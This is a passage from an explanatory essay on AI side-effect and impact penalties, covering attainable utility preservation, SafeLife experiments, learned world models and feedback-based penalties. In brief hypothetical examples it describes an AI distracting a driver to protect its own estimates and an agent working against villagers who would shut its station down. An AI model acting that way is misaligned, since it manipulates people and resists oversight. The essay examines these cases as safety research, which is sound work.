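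People's sense of impact seems to depend less on how they describe the world. Turner expects a $20,000 bonus to feel just as big to someone who has no idea what anything is made of. In a harder case, a new description seems to wipe out the sense of impact. Someone reads physics textbooks, decides that love can't exist because there are only particles, and no longer knows what counts as a big deal. Turner, who went through a similar crisis, thinks this person has lost track of whether anything is worth wanting. His own sense of impact returned to normal when his crisis ended.

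Turner rules out a description that lumps everything into a single state, but he accepts any other "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". Someone who thinks penalties miss whatever the model omits can accept this. Two models that both contain the village well may describe it differently and still represent the same damage. But a model that contains neither the well nor anything that depends on it doesn't meet Turner's condition.

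### What people can achieve and what the agent can achieve

The theory is about people's attainable utility, which is hard for a machine to calculate. A reader called riceissa, commenting on the essay, objected that the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the categories people use to describe the world. Without it, the AI would either do nothing, to avoid causing a bad impact, or make a lot of mistakes. If researchers did teach an AI human values, riceissa couldn't see what the theory would add to safety.

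Another reader, Matthew Barnett, answered that errors may matter less here. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal may do terrible damage, but one that uses slightly wrong goals only to measure its impact may still detect most of that impact. He cited *Conservative Agency*, which found that agents tended to keep the ability to pursue the correct goal even when it was not among their auxiliary rewards. Turner agreed with Barnett but also rejected the objection's premise. He replied that his theory was "descriptive; it's about why people find things impactful", and that he had not yet discussed what anyone should build. Since inferring people's attainable utility directly looked hard, he suggested finding a design that didn't require it.

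Attainable utility preservation is a design of that kind, because it measures the agent's own abilities. An exchange between Turner and a third commenter, johnswentworth, showed why Turner kept the penalty separate from the theory. People's goals refer to things in their own world models, and some of those things don't exist. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, for example. An AI told to preserve that person's expected success could convince them that many ghosts were happy, and it isn't clear what preserving their actual success would mean. Turner added the case of a driver who, if they keep thinking, will realise that the car is about to go off a cliff. That would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve, so the AI has a reason to distract them. He conceded that the theory wasn't precise enough to serve as an objective. The penalty is only meant to stop the agent from drastically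 disempowering people, and doesn't require it to help them.

Measuring the agent's abilities instead of those of the people affected needs a justification. In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Turner that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can't use it any more, not because the robot can't. Turner said a big part of the answer was convenience, since it is hard to specify everything a person can do. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they really want, there is a limit to how far it can have set them back. This assumes that the robot's abilities are a fair guide to theirs, which Turner said isn't always true, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

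### How a random goal can register damage

The penalty also relies on goals being correlated. A dead agent can't achieve anything, and a faster one can achieve most things sooner, so an event that makes one goal easier or harder to achieve often affects others too. In *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner argues that almost any significant change to a game level shifts the attainable utility of many goals at once, and that such changes are often hard to undo. One of his gridworlds contains a "human", which is a block that paces back and forth. If the agent bumps into the block, the block disappears and the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. This changes how much auxiliary reward the agent can attain, even though nobody told it to value the block.

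In the 20-state room with one vase, suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent's attainable utility is the best score it can reach, ignoring travel time. Breaking the vase leaves ten reachable states. The best of the 20 states is equally likely to have the vase whole or broken, so breaking it lowers the attainable utility for any one goal with probability 1/2. With five independent goals, the probability that breaking the vase lowers none of their attainable utilities is 1/32, or about 3%. Turner likewise found that about five random rewards were enough in his gridworlds.

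The size of the penalty, however, varies widely with the model. The best of $n$ such scores averages $n/(n+1)$, so breaking the vase lowers the average from $20/21$ to $10/11$, a drop of about 0.043. In the model that tracks 1,000 wells separately, poisoning one also removes half the states, but the best of the remaining $2^{999}$ is almost as good as before, so the average drops by only about $10^{-301}$. If the model tracks only the number of poisoned wells, the drop is about $10^{-6}$. Discounting would make the losses larger by giving nearby states more weight. Even so, a penalty based on goals drawn at random state by state clearly depends on how the designers divided the world into states, and it can be tiny even when the agent loses half its options.

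A fixed goal does better. If the goal is to keep at least 990 wells clean, the agent calculates the same values whether its model tracks each well or only the number poisoned. But someone has to choose which variables to state the goal in. Filan raised this problem with the example of air, which one can describe by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule. Turner wanted neither description and suggested stating auxiliary goals in the same kind of terms as the agent's main task, which will usually mean objects and their properties. That is practical advice, but if the task's description doesn't mention wells, the auxiliary goals won't either.

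### A technician and a stranger

Indirect protection therefore works only if the harm changes something in the agent's model that at least one auxiliary goal depends on, and does so before discounting makes the change negligible.

Suppose a technician visits the pumping station every week to repair the pumps and clear the access road. The agent's model includes the visits and what they accomplish, but nothing about the technician's health or feelings. The two auxiliary goals, a full storage tank and a clear road, are each worth 10. An action that puts the technician in hospital lowers their values to 4 and 7, for a scaled penalty of 9/20, or 0.45. The penalty gives the agent a reason not to cause the injury, even though nobody named the technician as something to protect.

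A stranger at the far end of the valley drinks water that the station has polluted and ends up in the same hospital. The stranger never visits the station and has no dealings with anyone who does. Both goals are still worth 10, so the penalty is zero. On Turner's theory of impact, the two injuries may be equally bad, since either can severely limit what a person can do with their life. The penalties differ because only the technician's injury affects the agent's prospects.

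Small changes to the story can reverse these results. If an inspector would close the station after the stranger's illness, the penalty counts the harm, provided the model includes inspectors and the closure comes soon enough. The technician loses protection if a replacement is always available, or if the injury is painful but doesn't interfere with the work, because the penalty protects only the technician's usefulness to the agent's auxiliary goals. Later effects also count for less. If the agent acts once a day with a discount factor of 0.97, a repair missed a year from now counts for about 0.000015 of one missed today.

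In a June 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner acknowledged that side effects show up in the auxiliary values when an agent physically interacts with nearby objects, but that effects on the other side of the world might not, which seemed to him a harder case. He also accepts that whether running over a cat is worse than running over a pigeon depends on people's values, and that an agent would need more information to rank such harms.

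### A penalty that made things worse

The best experimental evidence for this view comes from SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. These rules produce stable patterns, repeating patterns and chaos, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells next to it. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile, and it isn't told to leave them alone.

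To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the final board with the board as it would have been without the agent. Because some levels contain spawners, cells that keep producing yellow life at random, they averaged each board over 1,000 further states. They scaled the resulting score by the greatest damage possible in each level and never showed it to the agent in training. Even untouched yellow patterns score about 0.1 by chance.

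They also trained agents with a crude penalty $\lambda$ for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards with no random elements, the penalty made agents safer but worse at the task. When the task was to remove red cells, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 cut the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.10, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.53. With spawners on the board, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. New yellow cells counted as departures from the starting state, so the agent kept destroying them. Its average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. This is the kind of interference expected from the sushi example. The Partnership on AI, which released SafeLife, said that its penalty was not a good way to measure side effects.

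### One random reward in SafeLife

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on the same benchmark, SafeLife. It has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn the value of a goal that scores each one at random. They needed a goal that was uninformative about the task but still learnable, so they got one from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and is trained to rebuild the image from it.

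The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect pictures of the game. The autoencoder learned to compress each picture into a single number, whose meaning nobody chose, and this number became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the Q-values of that reward over a million steps. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task's reward minus the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

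Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler encoding, which shrank the picture and added up its pixels with random weights. The table gives the damage to green patterns as a share of the damage done by an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Damage with the learned encoding | Task reward with the learned encoding | Damage with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher than without a penalty | Same as a different algorithm with no penalty |
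| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | About 100% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly above 63% |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | 52% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the penalty on changed cells usually left the agent wandering about without earning anything there. On the three static tasks, that crude penalty was at least competitive on damage and did better than AUP on two of them, though it usually earned less reward. This isn't surprising, since counting changed cells is close to the right measure when nothing on the board moves by itself. AUP has an advantage when changes are reversible. If an agent can go from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, the value of a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ between the two states by more than

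$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At SafeLife's $\gamma$ of 0.97, the bound is about 2 for $k = 2$, compared with a maximum of about 33. An agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back with little penalty.

One auxiliary reward was enough, although the much smaller gridworlds had needed about five. Turner and colleagues suspected that this was because the values of different goals rise and fall together, so wrecking a pattern lowers most of them. Their other results fit this explanation less neatly. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised them. Longer codes of 4, 16 or 64 numbers mostly led to more damage than a single number, presumably because the agent found the resulting rewards harder to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) pointed out that the effect of a richer code therefore can't be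 separated from the effect of bad value estimates. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task, which would explain why it sometimes earned more reward with a penalty than without one.

Other reviewers admired the result but called it a proof of concept, noted large overlaps between the results of different methods, and wanted a comparison with relative reachability. The main comparison scored agents on the levels they had trained on. Damage tended to rise as the number of levels grew, although AUP still did less damage than the unpenalised agent when every episode used a new level. Turner's blog post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reported a lot of variation between sets of levels. He later added a warning that the post wrongly treats a reward function as specifying a goal, whereas reward is better understood as a signal that shapes the system during training.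 The warning doesn't affect the damage measurements, but it weakens the inference from "the agent could pursue this goal" to conclusions about a trained system's goals.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attempt to replicate the SafeLife results. *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, by a programmer called udeepam, adapts the code to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the agent's own values with scores from outside evaluators. Turner had lowered his hopes by 2021. He told AXRP that even if someone built a reliable way to set a limit on impact, competing firms would keep raising the limit.

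The SafeLife experiments show that a penalty can protect something nobody named. Neither the task reward nor the penalty singled out green cells, and the auxiliary reward compressed the whole picture into one number. But the autoencoder learned from pictures that included the green cells, and the network that estimated the Q-values used the game's own record of the cells around the agent. The agent also caused damage by touching or approaching things, so harm started close to it even when it spread. The experiments therefore tested the agent only in the technician's situation, not the stranger's. Turner and colleagues noted that they had not yet tried AUP where the agent sees only part of the state.

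## The view that a capable agent's learned model will contain what matters

An agent that preserves only its own options has no reason to protect a stranger whom its model leaves out. Optimists about learned models expect such omissions to become rarer as agents improve. They argue that a designer who writes a model by hand for one pumping station may well forget a nearby village, but an agent that learns its model from broad experience can't become very capable without learning about villages, wells and people. On this view, the agents most able to do damage will also have the models that an impact penalty requires.

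### Whoever an agent can threaten, it has to represent

In a comment on the 2019 essay by Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout), Ricardo Meneghin defended measuring impact by differences between states of the world. Responding to Turner's example of the scrambled stars, he wrote that real agents compare states in their own internal representations, not complete physical descriptions of the universe. He expected a useful agent's representation to match people's sense of what matters quite closely. For example, such an agent gives no weight to the air it displaces as it moves, because the air doesn't affect its utility.

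Meneghin then considered an agent for which humans are so important that it may need to kill them to attain its goals. He argued that such an agent must have a representation that gives humans a lot of weight, and that this provides a "useful impact measure for free".

The argument is attractive because it implies that protection grows along with danger. An agent must represent people to plot against them, so any agent that can do so already has the concepts a penalty would use. Designers wouldn't have to list those concepts or teach them separately. The argument does make the further assumption that whatever an agent models in detail also weighs heavily in the penalty.

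### What a larger vocabulary could expose

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, make a more cautious case. They work on symbolic planning, in which a program describes the world as a list of true-or-false facts and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Traditionally, people wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered exactly the parts of the model they wanted to change or keep. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know everything the model contains. Klassen and colleagues therefore expect learned models to make incomplete goals more common, and they describe six ways this can happen. The table applies each to the pumping station and adds whether an impact penalty could still count the harm.

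| Why the goal is incomplete | At the pumping station | Can a penalty count the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer doesn't realise that a side effect is possible | The designer has never heard of the underground flow, but the model includes it | Yes |
| The designer misunderstands what a term in the model refers to | The designer asks for "clean" water, and the model's term means only "free of sediment" | Only if another term covers poison |
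| The designer doesn't know all the model's terms | The model tracks the well, but the designer doesn't know how to mention it | Yes |
| The model has no term for the side effect | The model has no well | No, unless something else in it changes |
| The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible | The model has the well but not the flow | No, unless something else in it changes |
| An untrained user expects common sense | The user says "get rid of the waste" and assumes that nobody will be poisoned | Yes, if the model predicts the poisoning |

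Some future learned models may be general-purpose and have very large vocabularies. Klassen and colleagues point out that such a model "can expose side effects" that its users never considered. A planner could then try to avoid them, in the simplest case by changing as few facts as possible. In the table's terms, the larger vocabulary means that the model includes the well even though the designer forgot to mention it, and a penalty can deal with that case.

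This works only if the learning algorithm finds a vocabulary that can describe possible side effects as well as the goals people are likely to state. Klassen and colleagues call for more work on learning effects of actions that are not relevant to a particular objective, and they warn that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate on learned representations. They are proposing how to build models and do not predict that capable agents will have such models anyway. A learned model is not guaranteed to include these additional effects, because it compresses what it observes, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this compression as relative to the task.

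### A beaver, a raccoon and a trail of oil

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of what a planner can do once its model has the necessary vocabulary. On a grid of cells with some walls, a robot truck has to reach a factory, and it leaks oil onto every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's goal mentions only the factory, but the model records whether each cell has oil on it and includes rules for how oil spreads and whom it stops.

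The planner scores a plan $\pi$ by what it prevents others from doing afterwards. Let $H$ be a list of pairs, each consisting of an agent $i$ and a goal $G$ that the agent could have reached before the truck moved. Let $w(G,i)$ be the importance of that goal and $s_\pi$ the state in which the plan leaves the world. The score is

$$\text{Score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i) \in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ from } s_\pi\right],$$

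where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. To compute the score, the planner imagines finishing the truck's task, saves a copy of the resulting state, lets each animal try for each of its goals from that copy, and adds a cost for every failure. The cheapest plan overall is the one that blocks the least.

With all weights at 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3, because the oil cuts the animals off from the tree, the wood and the fountain. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones lowers the score to 1. The beaver can then reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, though not by the route it had planned.

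This score measures the animals' abilities, whereas AUP measures the agent's own. Klassen and colleagues explain the difference with a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. In principle, such a score could also protect the stranger at the far end of the valley.

But the oil facts alone did not protect the animals. When the planner minimised only the number of changed facts, the unintended changes fell from 17 to 13 and all three animal goals remained blocked. The improvement came from the list $H$, which the researchers wrote themselves, although they suggest that future systems might learn such goals from data. They also wrote the model by hand to include the relevant facts. If they had left out the oil, the direct route would have scored 0, and cleaning could not have improved the score. The experiment therefore shows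 that a planner can use a rich vocabulary, but it does not show that an agent would learn one.

Large vocabularies also take time to process. In a storage problem from the same experiments, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant duplicates raised the total time to produce a plan that preserved others' goals from about 17 seconds to about 102. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. Klassen and colleagues attribute part of the increase to their simple method of listing every possible action, which better software might avoid.

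### What a competent agent must have learned

The best formal support for the optimistic view comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models* (first titled *General agents need world models*). They proved that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently competent agent acts on enough different goals can reconstruct an approximate world model from its choices. The agent must therefore have learned the information in that model, even if nobody built a model into it. Richens and colleagues object that an older theorem that was supposed to establish something similar, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that the agent's choices are not random, which is also true of an agent that does the same thing in every situation.

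Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must be good at every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals. More precisely, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ the probability reconstructed from the agent's choices. For $n$ greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

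$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose that dumping waste in the pit contaminates the well with probability 0.3, and that someone can clean the well between dumps. The agent must dump 100 times, and it chooses in advance whether to aim for contaminating the well at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is small, a competent agent chooses "more than $r$". As $r$ rises past about 30, it switches to "at most $r$". Dividing the switching point by the number of dumps gives an estimate of the probability of contamination.

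The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it lies within about 0.07 of the true 0.3. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so even an agent that fails most long tasks must have an accurate model if the tasks are long enough. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the reconstructed models still had low average error.

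The theorem has limits that matter for side effects. If the chance of contamination is only 1 in 1,000, the bound for the same agent is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the theorem allows the agent to treat the contamination as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may not have to learn rare transitions. They also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

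The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent observes it fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes anything irreversible, such as a death or a broken vase that nobody can mend. The proof needs this assumption because it requires the agent to repeat the same transition many times, and an agent can't repeat a transition it can't undo. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of harm that relative reachability was designed to detect.

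Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. This would suit an impact penalty, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. However, the extraction procedure works by setting goals that mention the transition in question, so someone has to ask about the well to find out what the agent has learned about it.

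### Competent at which goals?

The theorem guarantees knowledge of the well only if the agent is competent at goals that involve the well. A general assistant that also manages the village's water supply might meet this condition. An agent trained only to run pumps might not, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to model the well accurately.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent keeps performing optimally when its environment changes in many different ways, one can recover a causal model of all the variables that influence its utility from its choices. A stranger's illness that never affects the agent's score is not one of those variables, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent's model includes it. The result also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment it is scored on, such as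 classifying images, so it doesn't apply to an agent that dumps waste.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2025 theorem to agents that succeed with only some of their possible actions. Competence then implies a partial world model, which covers the actions that reliably achieve what the agent intends. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it, but the same action fails from across the room. The guarantee covers the successful grasp but not whatever the arm might knock over in the failed one, even though accidents are likely in such cases.

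Khetarpal and colleagues also found a practical advantage in predicting less. In a simulated task with three blocks, a language model that considered only feasible actions found a rewarding state after an average of 2.75 simulated attempts, while the same kind of model considering all actions found none in the four attempts allowed. The experiment was small, but it illustrates why designers may prefer agents that don't try to predict everything.

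*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The extension requires goals that refer to the true state of the world, such as "the well is clean". If goals refer only to observations, such as "the gauge reads full", an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on how the world works. A pump agent that earns its reward from gauge readings is closer to an agent whose goals refer only to observations.

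Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, give perhaps the clearest test of what competence requires. They consider an agent that could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. A nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish two environments if they require different actions in a state the agent has to pass through, but it doesn't need to if the same actions are best in both for every goal.

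Suppose waste dumped in a pit leaks into the well in one valley but not in another. An agent rewarded only for cheap disposal should dump the waste in both, so it can act optimally without learning which valley it is in. An impact penalty doesn't necessarily help, because a penalty computed from a model without the leak is the same in both valleys and gives the agent no reason to look for one. The designers would first have to make the reward depend on the well in some other way.

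### Harm that needs no model of the victim

Meneghin's argument is most convincing for deliberate harm. An agent trying to stop the villagers from closing the station has to predict what they will do, and it can hardly do that without representing them. Many AI safety researchers worry most about this kind of case, in which a powerful agent works against people because they stand in its way.

An agent can still harm people it doesn't model. The pump agent can poison a village it has no concept of, because the groundwater carries the poison whether or not the agent predicts it. The South Korean robot vacuum cleaner likewise had no plan to harm the woman whose hair it mistook for dust. An agent needs some representation of a victim to plan a harm, but it can cause one through a physical connection alone. Side effects are often unplanned harms like these, since the agent has no need to bring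 them about.

Even deliberate harm may require only a narrow model of the victim. To keep the station open, the agent needs to predict complaints and inspections, but not who will fall ill. *Physical AI* points out that a state sufficient for ranking one policy's actions may be insufficient for optimising a different objective. A penalty computed from this model might count a change in the villagers' power to object but miss the damage to their health.

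A better argument for the optimists is that general-purpose agents do many kinds of tasks. Such an agent may help one user test drinking water and another plan a landfill, and doing both well requires knowledge of wells and groundwater, whether or not the agent ever has a reason to threaten anyone. This argument fits the 2025 theorem better than the argument from threats does, because it starts from competence at many goals. It also makes it unlikely that the agent's model leaves out wells entirely. But the agent may know that pits can leak into wells without knowing that a particular pit leaks into a particular well, and it may fail to apply its general knowledge when its task is to get rid of waste cheaply.

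## The view that people and outside checks must supply what the model lacks

If an agent doesn't know that a pit leaks into a well, planning more carefully won't reveal the leak, because the agent can only look for side effects among the consequences its model predicts. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as a change in the real world because a plan may have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. Some researchers conclude that people, or checks that people set up outside the agent, have to supply the missing information.

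An agent can learn from surprises, such as a sensor reading from a poisoned well. But the pump agent gets no reward for checking the well, and its tank and road will keep behaving as it expects, so someone else has to install the sensor, complain, write a rule or line the pit. Researchers have developed methods based on most of these interventions, which differ in how much the agent's model must already contain.

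### Learning a penalty from complaints

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that an agent learn its penalty after deployment. They extended the work in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). The agent first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for any state and action, including those that received no feedback. Finally, it plans again, giving its task priority over reducing the learned penalty.

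The ranking works through a slack $\delta$, which is the most task reward that people are willing to lose in order to reduce side effects. If $Q_1(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ for the task, the agent may choose only from the set

$$A_2(s) = \left\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta\right\},$$

and within that set it minimises the penalty. The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the slack over all the steps the agent will take. Suppose the pump agent chooses every day between dumping for 10 points and hauling for 7, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Hauling every day costs it $3/(1-0.9)$, or 30 points in total, so it may haul only if the slack is at least 30.

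To set the slack, designers don't need an exchange rate between the task and the harm, as they do with $\lambda$. This helps when the task is measured in minutes and the harm in the cost of cleaning a rug. If they know which actions are harmful, they can also calculate the smallest slack that avoids all harm by solving the task once with every action allowed and once with the harmful ones disabled, then taking the difference in value. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no slack is enough to avoid them.

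Saisubramanian and colleagues allow for an agent that observes a side effect only through the penalty for it. After enough complaints, the pump agent predicts a penalty for dumping, even if its model doesn't include the well. An impact penalty can't work this way, because it depends on a predicted change in the world.

They compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the agent records | Main weakness |
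|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | The penalty given | People can rarely put an exact figure on a harm |
| Approval or disapproval of single actions | No penalty or a fixed penalty | It doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm |
| Corrections while the agent works | No penalty for the corrected action, a fixed penalty for every alternative | Someone has to watch all the time |
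| Demonstrations of the whole task | A fixed penalty wherever the agent's own plan differs | The agent learns nothing about situations not shown |
| The agent's own exploration | The penalty it receives | It may do damage while learning |

The tests used a robot pushing a box past rugs and a car driving past puddles and pedestrians, both on 15-by-15 grids. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. Random questions and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 pieces of feedback, and corrections also worked with little feedback. Demonstrations did not always reduce the harm, even with many more of them.

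In tests by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the main weakness of an impact penalty was the information it was given. They adapted a penalty from Krakovna's work to use a model of side effects learned from feedback, and it performed poorly no matter how much feedback it had. The same penalty did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, sometimes almost as well as an agent that knew every harm in advance.

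A serious drawback of the ranking is that it puts the task first, so with a slack of 29, the pump agent keeps dumping no matter how many villagers complain. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, so it would not cover poisoning a village.

### When harmful and harmless situations look the same

The learned penalty also needs a feature that separates harmful situations from harmless ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing features unrelated to the task. The box-pushing robot no longer recorded what kind of floor it was on, so its training data showed only whether it was pushing the box, which was labeled bad in some feedback and fine in the rest. The car lost the features for puddles and pedestrians, leaving only its speed. Both agents became worse at avoiding side effects.

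The pump agent has the same problem at the 50 stations its model can't tell apart, only one of which has a leaking pit. Suppose a leak carries a penalty of 10. When one model state covers several real situations, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty, which here is 10/50, or 0.2. With a slack of 30 or more, the agent hauls at all 50 stations, because it will use its slack to lower the penalty even slightly. With less slack, it dumps at all 50, so no amount of slack makes it haul only at the station with the leak.

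*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that chooses which states to ask about and what form of feedback to request, taking into account the effort each form requires. In four simulated domains, it reduced side effects with relatively little feedback. But even with this method, an agent can't ask separately about two real situations that its model represents as the same state.

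### Asking before changing anything

Feedback of this kind usually arrives after the agent has acted. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent asks a person before it acts. It sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know whether it may change, and it treats changing the last group as forbidden until a person says otherwise.

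In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes require moving boxes or opening a door. Only the user knows which boxes hold fragile things. Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could matter. It doesn't ask about a feature if no best plan would change it, whatever the user said about the others. Here, it can skip one box and one door.

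If the user will answer only one query about $k$ features, the robot chooses the query that leaves the least room for regret. Let $u(q,c)$ be the value of the best plan it may follow after asking about the features in $q$, when the features in $c$ are the ones the user really would let it change. The robot picks the query with the smallest

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\left[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\right],$$

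where $q'$ is any other query of the same size. For example, suppose the robot's current safe route is worth 5 points, a route over the carpet 10 and a route that moves a box 8. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the box was allowed, for a regret of $8-5=3$. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is forbidden and the carpet was allowed, for a regret of $10-5=5$. It therefore asks about the carpet.

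Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method's questions matched those found by exhaustive search, and it took much less time than the search as the number of features per query grew. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), they looked for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

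However, the 2018 paper assumes that the agent "knows the complete MDP model", which is demanding for the pump agent. An agent without a well in its model can't ask whether it may change the well. If the model includes the well but not the leak, the agent drops the question as irrelevant because, in that model, none of the plans it considers would change the well's water. Although people supply the preferences, the method still relies on the agent to know what its actions do.

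### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

An agent may be able to notice that a situation is new even if it cannot identify what is new about it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this to protect things the designer forgot. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none in the environment where she trains the robot. Let $\tilde w$ be the list of weights in the reward she wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features the robot produces in training when it follows $\tilde w$. The model assumes that Alice tends to choose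 rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at designing the reward. Because the robot never encounters lava in training, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Alice's reward is therefore equally consistent with her hating lava, loving it or not caring about it, so the robot stays uncertain about the lava weight.

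That uncertainty protects nobody if the robot plans for the average. Suppose the pump agent can tell that one pit is unlike any its designers tested, and thinks that using it could carry an extra value of $-10$, 0 or $+10$ with equal probability. The average is 0, so dumping is still worth 10 and beats hauling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards instead:

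$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w \in W} w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of action and $W$ is a sample of the plausible weights. In the worst case, dumping is worth $10-10=0$, so the agent hauls.

They tested the idea with training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that also had 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 sensor numbers that tended to differ between types of ground. It still avoided the lava. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the sensor numbers that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, which is harder than matching a reward that was already such a sum.

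The method therefore needs less from the model than asking permission does. The agent needs no concept of a well, but its readings have to differ somehow when a well is at risk. If the leaking pit gives the same readings as the safe ones, the agent has no reason for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. They don't expect the method to work well if the available features can't express the true reward, as might happen if the robot described terrain only by its colour values.

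### Giving weight to other people's prospects

People could also tell the agent who else might be affected. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' future prospects to the agent's own reward. The approach doesn't require a list of who is present or what they can do. It requires a set of possible value functions $V$, each giving how well someone could fare from each state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for the final step becomes

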